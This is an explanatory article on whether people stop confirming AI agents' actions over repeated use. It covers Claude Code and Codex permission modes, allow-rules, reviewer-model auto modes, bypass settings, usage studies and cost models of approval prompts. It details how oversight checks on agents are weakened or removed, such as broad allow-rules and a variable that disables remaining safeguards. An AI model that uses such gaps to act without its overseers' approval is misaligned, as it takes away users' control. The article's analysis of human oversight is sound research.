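# Do users stop confirming AI actions? Automatic modes and trust over repeated use

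## What does confirming an AI's actions involve, and what is calibrated trust?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting in other software, for example by reading and editing files, running commands, opening web pages or sending messages. Some of these actions can delete work or leak data, so many agents first show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems on the market in April 2026 and found approval prompts in 15 of them. Many agents also have automatic modes, in which actions run without the user approving each one. Software settings and psychology both affect whether people who repeatedly approve actions end up using those modes, and whether their trust comes to match the agent's reliability. The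 vocabulary comes from product manuals and from research on autopilots and industrial control that predates language models.

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic sells, in its Manual mode and asks it to fix a failing login test. The agent reads a dozen files without asking, because Manual mode lets reads through. It proposes a change to one file and waits, and the developer allows it. Then it asks to run the tests. The prompt, as Anthropic reproduces it, has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a shell, a program that takes typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", the command npm test, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can give four answers:

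- Yes. The command runs this once.
- Yes, and don't ask again for npm test followed by anything. The command runs, and Claude Code saves an allow-rule, a standing permission that lets every matching action run without a prompt. This one holds for all later sessions in the same repository. (For file edits, the equivalent answer lasts only until the session ends.)
- Yes, and switch to auto mode. The command runs, and from then on a second model makes most of these decisions. Some prompts leave this answer out.
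- No. The developer can attach a reason, in which case the agent carries on with the reason in view. A bare refusal ends its turn.

Two of the three ways to agree also reduce the number of future prompts, so a user who wants fewer interruptions doesn't have to look for a settings menu.

### From full confirmation to almost none

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* distinguishes permission modes from sandboxes. A permission mode determines whether the agent asks before an action. A sandbox is a restricted environment that determines which files and networks the action can reach once it runs. Users combine the two, so the settings below are only roughly in order, and some can be used together.

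| Setting | What runs without the user's answer | What can still stop an action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval prompts (Claude Code's Manual mode) | File reads and a fixed list of read-only commands | The user, for most edits, commands and network requests |
| Automatic edits | Also file edits and common file commands, deletion included, inside the working folder | The user, for other commands |
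| Allow-rules | Every action that matches a saved pattern | The user, for whatever matches no pattern |
| Sandbox with prompts at its edge | Actions that stay inside the permitted files and networks | The operating system at the boundary, and the user when the agent asks to cross it |
| Model-reviewed mode | Routine actions, plus whatever the reviewer model allows | The reviewer model, and any rules the user has written |
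| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | Rules the user has written, and a few built-in checks |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox and asks for confirmation only when an action would cross its boundary, for instance by writing outside the permitted folders. The sandbox limits the damage that unreviewed actions can do, but Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can still delete the folder the user is working in.

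In a model-reviewed mode, a second model, the reviewer, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude Code's auto mode, the starting mode in recent versions, sends the reviewer most shell commands and network operations. Codex sends it only requests to leave the sandbox, so OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Both companies presented model review as a middle course. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex users previously chose between frequent approvals and a Full Access mode with little oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the same gap in Claude Code, where users either approved every file write and shell command or used the --dangerously-skip-permissions flag. Wang and colleagues recorded no production system in which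 a model judges whether an action fits the user's intent, which is hard to reconcile with these two products.

A bypass mode removes the reviewer model as well, though Claude Code keeps a few checks. It still blocks actions that the user's rules forbid and prompts for those that the rules say need confirmation. It also prompts before running commands that it recognises as deleting the home folder or the root of the file system. At a terminal, it refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. According to Anthropic, users can turn even this off by setting a variable named CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS. Claude Code also has a setting for automated scripts that refuses nearly everything it would otherwise have asked about, so a lack of prompts doesn't always mean that actions are allowed.

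Users can get close to bypass without choosing it, because allow-rules match the text of a command, which can be a poor guide to its effect. A rule for commands that begin with "git log" covers one harmless operation, but a rule for "git" covers every git command, including those that discard or publish work. Anthropic gives a worse example. The command "devbox run" runs other commands, so a rule that allows anything after it also allows the deletion of the current folder. Anthropic treats the "npm test" rule from the session above as narrow, but that command runs whatever code the test files contain, and the agent may have just written those files.

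If a rule allows all shell commands, a developer sees almost no shell prompts, even though the status bar still reads "manual mode on". Claude Code addresses this danger in auto mode by suspending allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, then restoring them when the session leaves that mode. A developer with such rules therefore gets more review of shell commands in auto mode than in manual mode. OpenAI also warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard".

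Saved rules also accumulate. When a user answers a prompt, Claude Code saves only what the chosen answer named, so each step is small, but the rule stays until someone deletes it. Wang and colleagues call this scope creep. They note that each "always allow" widens the boundary of what the AI may do without asking, and they found no principled mechanism for narrowing it again. A count of people in bypass modes will therefore miss some users whose saved rules mean they have effectively stopped confirming actions.

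### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the user's belief about how well the system will perform, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting the system's actions, delegating tasks to it or leaving its work unchecked. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automated systems, explains the distinction in detail. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In this account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is therefore an attitude shaped by beliefs rather than a belief itself. For approval prompts, the looser sense of trust as an estimate of how often the agent gets things right is usually enough.

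Circumstances often keep operators from using automation they trust. They may lack the time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people may also have to rely on a system they don't trust much. A developer with a deadline and forty prompts to answer is in roughly that position.

Trust and reliance tend to move together. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared users' last reported trust with how they responded to an AI system's next piece of advice. Across its task settings, the correlations were 0.50 to 0.78 between trust and over-reliance, and −0.74 to −0.90 between trust and under-reliance. These figures probably overstate the link, because the researchers grouped interactions by trust level before correlating, which averages away much of the variation between individual decisions.

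Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. Over-trust means that trust exceeds reliability; under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, means that it falls short. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its actions right and its user acts as if the figure were 99.9%. In 200 actions the agent will make about ten mistakes, while the user behaves as though the expected number were 0.2. Suppose also, for illustration, that a check takes half a minute and always finds the mistake, and that a missed mistake takes twenty minutes to repair. Checking all 200 actions takes 100 minutes and saves about 200 minutes of repairs, so it is worthwhile. At the error rate the user assumes, the same checks would save only about four minutes of repairs. Skipping them would be sensible if that rate were right, but it is fifty times too low.

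Under-trust is the reverse case, in which a user spends 100 minutes guarding against four minutes of repairs from an agent that is right 99.9% of the time. Lee and See link over-trust to misuse, relying on automation where one shouldn't, and under-trust to disuse, rejecting automation that works. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of the benefit.

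An agent's reliability differs from task to task, so a single percentage can mislead. Suppose the 95% agent takes 1,000 actions. Of these, 900 are routine edits and test runs, and it gets 98% of them right. The other 100 are unfamiliar tasks, such as changes to a live database, and it gets 68% of those right. That makes 18 mistakes plus 32, or 50 in all, which is 95% correct overall. A user who expects 95% on every task is right on average but slightly too cautious about the routine work and too trusting on the unfamiliar tasks, where they expect five mistakes and get 32. Those mistakes are also likely to do more harm.

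This user's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity and resolution. Trust has functional specificity when it follows the capability of particular functions instead of the whole system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability; with poor resolution, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI for lay users, similarly argues that people have to recognise situations of high and low reliability and adapt to them, and that shifting their average trust doesn't achieve this. This seems to be the standard that matters for approval prompts, because feeling 95% confident about every command doesn't help a user decide which ones to read more carefully.

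Calibrated trust is hard to measure. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how many times users follow the system's predictions. Agreement alone is a weak measure. A user who approves all 200 actions of the 95% agent makes the right call 95% of the time but catches none of the ten mistakes. If those ten were harmful, this user's detection rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer refuses, is zero.

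Raees and Papangelis therefore prefer a stricter test, which is whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They found 22 experiments that measured something like this, 20 of them with novices. Those experiments concern advice on decisions, so the test needs a slight adaptation for approval prompts, where over-reliance means approving a bad action and under-reliance means refusing a good one.

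### Three questions that need separate answers

"Do users stop confirming?" can mean "Do users change the setting that requires confirmation?" Software can log that change, but by itself it is weak evidence of what users believe. A developer may move the agent into an isolated container and turn off every prompt because nothing there is worth protecting, even if their trust in the agent hasn't changed. Or the vendor may change the default mode in an update, so the developer switches without deciding to.

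It can also mean that users go on pressing Yes and no longer read. Three terms describe different routes to poor checking:

- Habituation is the fall in attention to a stimulus as it is repeated. It can happen however good or bad the agent is, since what drives it is seeing the same box again.
- Approval fatigue is careless approving brought on by many prompts. Wang and colleagues write that one request to restructure a program's login code can set off dozens, and that users become "OK-button machines".
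- Complacency is too little monitoring of automation that usually works. It needs no prompts, so it can affect someone in an automatic mode as easily as someone in Manual.

A trusting disposition is different from all three. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, against 18.7% for the rest. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, though this still needs to be investigated.

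In a log of settings, a developer who reads the fiftieth prompt and one who approves it without reading it leave the same record, an approval in Manual mode. To tell them apart, someone has to measure attention directly, or insert a bad action among the good ones and see who refuses it.

The remaining question is whether trust becomes more accurate with use. Answering it requires measuring both how well the user expects the agent to perform on a kind of task and how well it actually performs. Trust can become more accurate with no visible change in behaviour. For example, a developer whose employer forbids automatic modes may learn over three months that the agent is good at tests and poor at database changes, and still read every prompt as carefully as on the first day. A colleague may have turned the prompts off in the first week, after five good runs, and learned nothing about the agent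 since.

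## Do experienced users turn confirmation off?

Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval about twice as often as new users do, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study of its own customers. The study compared people at different stages of use, so it doesn't show whether someone who answered prompts in October had stopped by January. Researchers outside the company have much less data, and the data on consumer agents include almost nothing about confirmation.

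### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

The approval figures come from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. They cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, in a study period that ends in early 2026. Anthropic also studied its public API, through which other companies build products on Claude models, but there it could examine only single actions and couldn't tell which of them belonged to the same session.

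Anthropic plotted the share of sessions using what it calls full auto-approve, in which Claude works without any manual approval, against the number of sessions an account had run. It smoothed the result with LOWESS, a curve-fitting method. At each point along the horizontal axis, LOWESS fitted a line to the nearest 15% of the data, giving closer points more weight, and used the line's value at that point for the curve. This reduces random variation but makes a sudden jump look like a slope.

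Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve. By about 750 sessions the share had passed 40%, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also reported. Over half of these experienced users' sessions were therefore still not on full auto-approve. Those include sessions in which a developer answers 200 prompts and, presumably, sessions in which saved allow-rules let 199 commands through and the developer answers only one prompt. The same person can also have sessions of both kinds, turning prompts off for a hobby project and keeping them on when working with customer data.

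Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but the shape of the curve is weak evidence for that. If a hundred developers each turned the prompts off on a different day, the average would rise just as gradually, even without smoothing the data. Anthropic also suggests that, because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, part of the rise may come from users who wanted more independence and changed the settings as they got to know the product.

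The second main result is that experienced users interrupt Claude more often while it is working. New users, with around ten sessions behind them, interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a message and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two results as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight". The Decoder was more skeptical, noting that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

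The switch to full auto-approve can't easily explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose the interruption rate depended only on whether a session used full auto-approve, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approve grew from a fifth of sessions to two fifths, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in those sessions and only 1% in the rest. That gap seems implausibly wide. More likely, experienced users interrupt more in either mode, or people who interrupt a lot are the ones who keep using the tool.

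Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to go on alone. A rising interruption rate suggests that somebody is at the screen, but what users can catch by interrupting depends on what they see.

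Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because one counts interventions per session and the other counts them per turn. But together they make it harder to assume that users normally intervene more often as they gain experience.

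### What users had changed by June 2026

Anthropic published further figures in August 2026, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The article argues for replacing manual approval with a reviewer model, so the company had an interest in showing how little manual approval people were doing. It gives three figures on settings:

- 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
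- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written an allow-rule for shell commands, as of June 2026, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

The 62% includes anyone who ever did either thing, even a developer who once told Claude Code to stop asking about npm test, so it doesn't show that a majority have given up confirming. Measures of this kind also rise with use even if behaviour stays constant. A user with a 0.2% chance of clicking "don't ask again" in each session would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 500 sessions.

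The 25% is a better measure of how much work starts with no review, but it counts sessions, and heavy users run more of them. If a tenth of users always started in bypass mode and ran three times as many sessions as everyone else, they would account for a quarter of all sessions. So the share of people who habitually work in bypass mode could be well under 25%, or above it if those people run fewer sessions than average.

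Allow-rules persist, so they come closest to a record of lasting decisions, but their significance depends on how broad they are. Anthropic says that 5% "allow any shell command outright" and that another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which run whatever code they receive. It considers such rules nearly equivalent to allowing everything.

The wording leaves it unclear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote a rule. If the base is all active command-line users, the two groups add up to 48%, close to the 49.5% who wrote any rule. That near match favours this reading, but it implies that only about 3% of rule-writers had kept to narrow rules, which would be surprising because Claude Code's own prompts offer narrow ones. If the base is rule-writers, about 24% of active command-line users, rather than 48%, had a rule that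 amounts to nearly unlimited shell access. Anthropic would have to clarify which base it used.

Unlike the February curve, these figures show that most users must have reduced their own approval prompts at least once, because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. They don't show when users did this, so they can't show whether long experience led to the change. A developer who switched to bypass mode on the first afternoon counts the same as one who switched after six months.

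### Did the same people change?

The February curve could rise even if no user changed their habits. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always auto-approve, while the other 80 never do. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second reached 750 sessions, 10 of the 26 remaining users would auto-approve, so the share would rise from 20% to about 38%.

| | New users | Users who reach 750 sessions |
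| --- | --- | --- |
| Always auto-approve | 20 | 10 |
| Never auto-approve | 80 | 16 |
| Share that auto-approves | 20% | 38% |

The share of auto-approval nearly doubles even though nobody changes a setting after the first day, because the people who never auto-approve drop out of the comparison faster. For the share to rise from 20% to 40% this way, auto-approvers would have to be about 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions.

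That is plausible given who could reach 750 sessions in this study. Someone who signed up right after 19 September 2025 had about 150 days before Anthropic published. Reaching 750 sessions would have taken five sessions every day, whereas a developer who ran two a day would have reached about 300. So Anthropic's "experienced" users are mostly its heaviest users, and few of them can have had even half a year of practice. People who don't wait at prompts can get through more sessions, and people who plan to run an agent all day have more reason to turn prompts off at the start.

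Selection could also have the opposite effect and make the curve understate how many people switch to auto-approval. If some users turn off the prompts, lose a day's work to a bad command and go back to writing code by hand, they will be missing from the data on experienced users. Those who remain would then auto-approve less than the full group would have. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

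Other changes over the same months, such as better models, could have led individual users to switch even if experience played no special part. A user's 750th session is often on a newer model than their first, and it may be sensible to check a better model less. Anthropic argues that better models are not the whole explanation, because the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without a jump at each new model. But turn length is only indirect evidence of who approves Claude's actions. Median turns stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

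The product also changed. Anthropic says that Claude Code "improves daily", and any feature that makes it easier or safer to work without prompts would tend to raise auto-approval among both new and experienced users. On a curve plotted only by session number, some of that increase would look like an effect of experience, because later sessions tend to happen later in the year.

The tasks also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. The estimated value of an average session,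 based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%.

The number of actions to approve depends on the task. In the same study, each message from a user who seemed expert at the task led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. A model rated expertise as command of the subject, which a person can have in their first session. Still, someone who hands over bigger pieces of work has more actions to approve per instruction. The February study also found a difference between tasks on the public API, where 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. The new mix of work needn't push everyone towards automatic modes, because a developer may let an agent draft a document unsupervised but still want a prompt before it changes a live server.

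In OpenAI's data on Codex, users and tasks changed at the same time. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who aren't developers. Over roughly the same period, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which gives them at least three streams of actions to approve, whatever they think of the agent. Most of the authors work for OpenAI, and two others took part as paid contractors.

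Data that followed the same users over time would separate most of these explanations. The simplest test would take only the accounts that reached 750 sessions and check how often they auto-approved in their first 50. If they already auto-approved about 40% of sessions, the rise came from which users stayed. If they started at 20%, like everybody else, the rise came from users switching to auto-approval. A figure in between would show how much each effect contributed. In the example above, 10 of the 26 veterans auto-approved from the start, so the group's rate would stay at 38% throughout.

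A second comparison would hold the session count fixed and vary the month. If people in their tenth session in February auto-approved more than people in their tenth session in October, something other than their own experience had changed, such as the models, the product or the kind of person signing up. The dates when users switched to auto-approve would show whether switches cluster after a model release or after a long run of prompts. It would also help to count the users who turned prompts back on and to compare each person's settings on similar tasks. Anthropic knows how many sessions each account has run and whether each session was on full auto-approve, so it could probably make at least the first two comparisons with its existing data.

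Until someone does, the best guess is that both things happen. Many people have clearly reduced their own confirmation prompts, since nothing else explains the settings data, but the doubling from 20% to 40% probably overstates how much a typical user changes.

### Evidence on other coding tools

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked practitioners about their own habits. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Two thirds of the interviewees used Claude Code, and others used GitHub Copilot, Codex, Gemini CLI or Cursor. None of the companies that make these tools ran the study, but the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages can't be generalized to all developers.

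In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. This is some of the better evidence that individuals change, because nobody in the selection example changed, so nobody there could truthfully give that answer. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people are reporting on their own carelessness. However, the question was about how careful people were, so the answers don't show whether they changed their settings.

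About a fifth of respondents (20.6%) approved requests by default, and 40.2% sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring. One interviewee sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. But 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. In the full sample, 61% had used AI assistants for more than a year, so a sizeable minority seems to keep confirming well after the point where Anthropic's curve starts to rise.

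In the interviews, some people gave blanket approval but kept particular tools, credentials or sensitive code off-limits, so "on" and "off" seem too crude as categories. In the survey, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 82.2% were more willing to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. This fits the earlier point about sessions. Many experienced users may have settled on turning confirmation off only for some kinds of work, which would make the curve level off below 100%.

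Logs would be better evidence than recollections, and *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to make them public. The developers used eight main coding agents, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The researchers calculated the interruption rate for Claude Code alone to allow comparison with Anthropic's study.

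Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the committed code the agent had written. The rate was stable over time, even as the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

Anthropic found that the interruption rate rose from 5% to 9% as people completed more sessions, whereas Baumann and colleagues tracked it over calendar time, when a steady inflow of newcomers could hold the average down, so this isn't a failed replication. How much code the agent writes also doesn't show whether it needs permission to run a command. But if developers generally made up for delegating more by interrupting more, we would expect some increase here, and the rate barely moved. Perhaps they correct the agent afterwards instead, since users pushed back on the result of a finished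 turn after nearly half of all prompts.

### Agents for shopping, email and browsing

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Harvard and the AI search company Perplexity, is the largest study of behaviour outside software development. The team analysed hundreds of millions of queries made between 9 July and 22 October 2025 in Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email client, so ordinary web searches didn't count.

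People mostly used agents for everyday chores. Productivity tasks such as editing documents and managing accounts made up 36% of agentic queries, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. Personal use accounted for 55% of the queries.

The Comet data can't show whether users give up confirmation, because Comet asks for little confirmation in the first place. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of agents on the market, notes that Comet proceeds on its own once the user has started it. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, stops for approval before sensitive operations. Comet users decide whether to delegate a task, and the data include only the tasks they delegated. An Indian Express article on consumer agents pointed out that such data can't show why people felt comfortable delegating those tasks or which tasks they kept for themselves.

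Unlike Anthropic's published curve, Yang and colleagues' study tracked the same people over time, in a sample of 100,000 agent users. Their queries shifted from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers. This could reflect growing trust, with people starting on low-stakes errands and moving on to work that matters more to them. They could equally have tried the agent on a film or a holiday because it was new, then kept using it for the jobs where it saved time.

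In the Comet data, the average user in the first group to get access, on 9 July, also made nine times as many agentic queries as the average user in the group admitted on 2 October. Selection surely explains part of this gap, since the first group consisted largely of subscribers to Perplexity's most expensive plan. But the first group also had 15 weeks to make queries, while the last had less than three. Per day of access, the early users made about 1.7 times as many queries.

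The only evidence on consumers' views of approval itself comes from surveys. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, asked consumers what they would let an AI tool do. According to Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised*, 37% of those in North America were ready to let AI make final decisions and act for them, or handle routine tasks and minor decisions. For most uses, more than half of respondents were willing to let AI act if they could approve or undo the action.

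Okta has a commercial interest in the finding that customers want control over permissions. What people say they would allow is also weaker evidence than what they do, especially for products many of them haven't used. In addition, the question combines two different forms of control. Approving a purchase means answering a prompt before it happens, while undoing it means letting the agent go ahead and checking later. Someone who only wants to be able to undo purchases might be content with an automatic mode.

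Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, told The Indian Express that he expects consumers' reluctance to ease as they build "calibrated trust" through experience with agents. He compared this to people who stop being sceptical of driverless taxis after riding in one. The comparison is slightly awkward, because one safe ride changes how people feel but gives them little evidence of how often the car makes mistakes. Puntoni also thinks that many people will never deliberately choose to adopt an agent, because companies will add automation to products they already use. In that case, a rise in delegation among consumers would be even weaker evidence of trust than the rise in Claude Code is.

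There is a little evidence on what non-programmers choose when they are offered an alternative to approval prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without professional software backgrounds each supervised a simulated day of an agent's everyday work. Salerno and colleagues report that participants who could set standing rules in advance chose "ask" for most of them, so they still had to decide on those actions as they came up. They set these rules before any prompts arrived, which makes them comparable to users at the very start of Anthropic's curve, where about four in five sessions did not yet use full auto-approve.

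## Why do users stop confirming?

An approval prompt always costs the user some time, but it prevents a loss only when the proposed action is harmful and the user refuses it. Whether confirming is worthwhile therefore depends on four quantities: q, the chance that an action is harmful; d, the user's detection rate; L, the loss that a refusal avoids; and c, the cost of the prompt. Confirming pays when

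q × d × L > c

Suppose a developer's time is worth $60 an hour and each prompt takes ten seconds, or about $0.17 of that time. Suppose also that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that a harmful action costs $1,000 if it gets through. If the developer catches every harmful action, each prompt prevents $1.00 of loss on average, six times its cost. If they catch only 13.6%, a measured rate discussed below with the evidence on repeated prompts, each prompt prevents about $0.14, less than its cost. A drop in attention alone can therefore make confirming not worth the time, even if the developer's opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

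However, someone who has stopped reading prompts usually doesn't spend ten seconds on each one. A reflexive click might take two seconds and cost about $0.03. At a detection rate of 13.6%, it would still prevent losses larger than that, so clicking through the prompts is better than turning them off, though much worse than reading them. Turning them off is better only if most of the ten seconds goes on noticing the prompt and returning from another window, because a careless approval then costs nearly as much as a careful one.

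Users are tempted to click Yes without reading because it saves time on every prompt, and on 999 prompts out of 1,000 a careful reader would also have clicked Yes.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a calculation of this kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It also counts false alarms, which for approval prompts are refusals of good actions. If our developer wrongly refuses one good action in 100 and each refusal wastes $5 of work, false alarms add about $0.05 to the cost of each prompt. The paper also discusses criteria other than expected value. Someone who couldn't recover from losing a customer database might sensibly keep the prompts even if the average loss looks small.

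Each common explanation for why users stop confirming corresponds to a change in one term of the inequality. The table starts from the careful developer (d = 1) and changes one quantity at a time.

| Term | Explanation | Confirming stops paying when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q, as the user estimates it | Learned trust | The estimate falls below 1 in 6,000 |
| d | Habituation or approval fatigue | The user catches fewer than about 17% of harmful actions |
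| c | Longer tasks, or several agents at once | A prompt costs more than a minute of the user's time |
| L | A sandbox, backups or version control | A harmful action costs less than about $167 |

Only q relates to trust in the agent. Users who turn the prompts off inside an isolated container, for example, are responding to a low L.

### Why prompts cost more on longer and parallel tasks

Ten seconds is a reasonable estimate for a developer who is already looking at the screen. But a developer might give the agent a half-hour task and go to a meeting. If the agent stops for approval after two minutes, it does nothing for the other 28. If having the result on time is worth $5, that prompt costs thirty times as much as the ten-second one, and more than the $1.00 of loss that a perfectly careful answer would prevent.

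Running several agents has a similar effect. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer at most one question per period. The model adds a penalty for each period a task stays unfinished, and separate penalties for interrupting the person and for the time they spend answering. If the person is available in a quarter of periods, a single question takes four periods on average to get an answer. Four questions submitted together take 16 periods on average to clear, and each agent waits an average of ten.

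The agents in this model ask for missing information, which they can also search for themselves. An agent can't find permission by searching, but requests for it queue in the same way. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately gives the best order for answering, because that order depends on everything else that is waiting. So c isn't a fixed property of a prompt. They also show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since the person can answer while it carries on. An agent that stops work at every prompt makes confirmation more burdensome than it needs to be.

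Unnecessary prompts also make the necessary ones less useful. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* argues that attention is scarce, so every false alarm or needless interaction leaves less of it for other things that need it. Suppose 20 prompts about harmless file reads lower a user's chance of catching the next risky command from 90% to 60%. If that command has a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, the harmless prompts raise the expected loss by $3, in addition to taking up the user's time.

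Confirmation can also save time when mistakes build on one another. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes ten steps without an error in only about 60% of runs. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models a process in which the user confirms the current state at each checkpoint. If something is wrong, the user returns to the last verified state, inspects the steps one by one until they find the first error, and corrects it. The agent then redoes the work from there. For each possible interval between checkpoints, the model adds the time to confirm to the expected time for repair. An algorithm then works backwards from the final step to pick the checkpoints that minimise the total.

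Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Intermediate checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The experiment didn't compare them with a prompt at every step, and the model assumes that users who check a state can tell whether it is right. Still, the results suggest that people may be rejecting the number and placement of prompts more than confirmation itself. In an earlier interview study by the same team, seven of eight participants disliked having to wait until the end to check, while one said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

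### What a clean record proves

Learned trust is the most flattering explanation, since it suggests that users have seen enough to know the agent is safe. How much evidence they need depends on how large the loss could be. If harmful actions occur independently with probability q, the chance of n harmless actions in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on q, the largest value reasonably compatible with a clean record. This bound is about 3/n when n is fairly large.

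After 300 harmless actions, the chance of harm could still be as high as 1%. If the loss would be $1,000, a 1% chance gives each unchecked action an expected cost of $10, sixty times the cost of a ten-second check. The developer would need about 18,000 harmless actions to bring that upper bound below the break-even point of 1 in 6,000. If the worst possible loss were $10, break-even would be 1 in 60 and about 180 harmless actions would be enough. So after a week, a developer may well have enough evidence to stop confirming edits in a throwaway folder, but almost certainly not enough to stop confirming edits to a production database.

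The bound is an upper limit, so the agent may be far safer than 3/n implies. A user can also draw on evidence from elsewhere, such as published tests or the experience of a whole company. But the calculation assumes that all the actions carry the same risk. If 297 of the 300 approvals were for test runs and three were for database changes, the relevant record for the next database change is three clean actions, which is compatible with a 63% chance of harm.

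The AI's record may also be worse than it looks. A user who approves actions without reading them learns that one was harmful only if the damage is visible. They would notice a deleted folder, but might not notice a password sent to the wrong server. Fatigue can therefore lead to misplaced trust, because users count the harmful actions they miss as successes and then feel justified in checking even less.

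### When someone else bears the loss

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that computer users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because the effort of following it far outweighs the harm it would prevent them from suffering. Approving many AI actions without checking them could be rational for the same reason, but the person who answers the prompt often isn't the one harmed by a mistake.

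Suppose the developer personally bears $100 of the $1,000 loss in the example, as an unpleasant afternoon and some damage to their reputation. A careful check is then worth $0.10 to them and costs $0.17 of their time, so they turn the prompts off. For the company as a whole, the check is still worth $1.00. Both calculations are correct, and better information about the agent wouldn't make them agree. If customer records leak, the customers may also bear losses that neither calculation includes.

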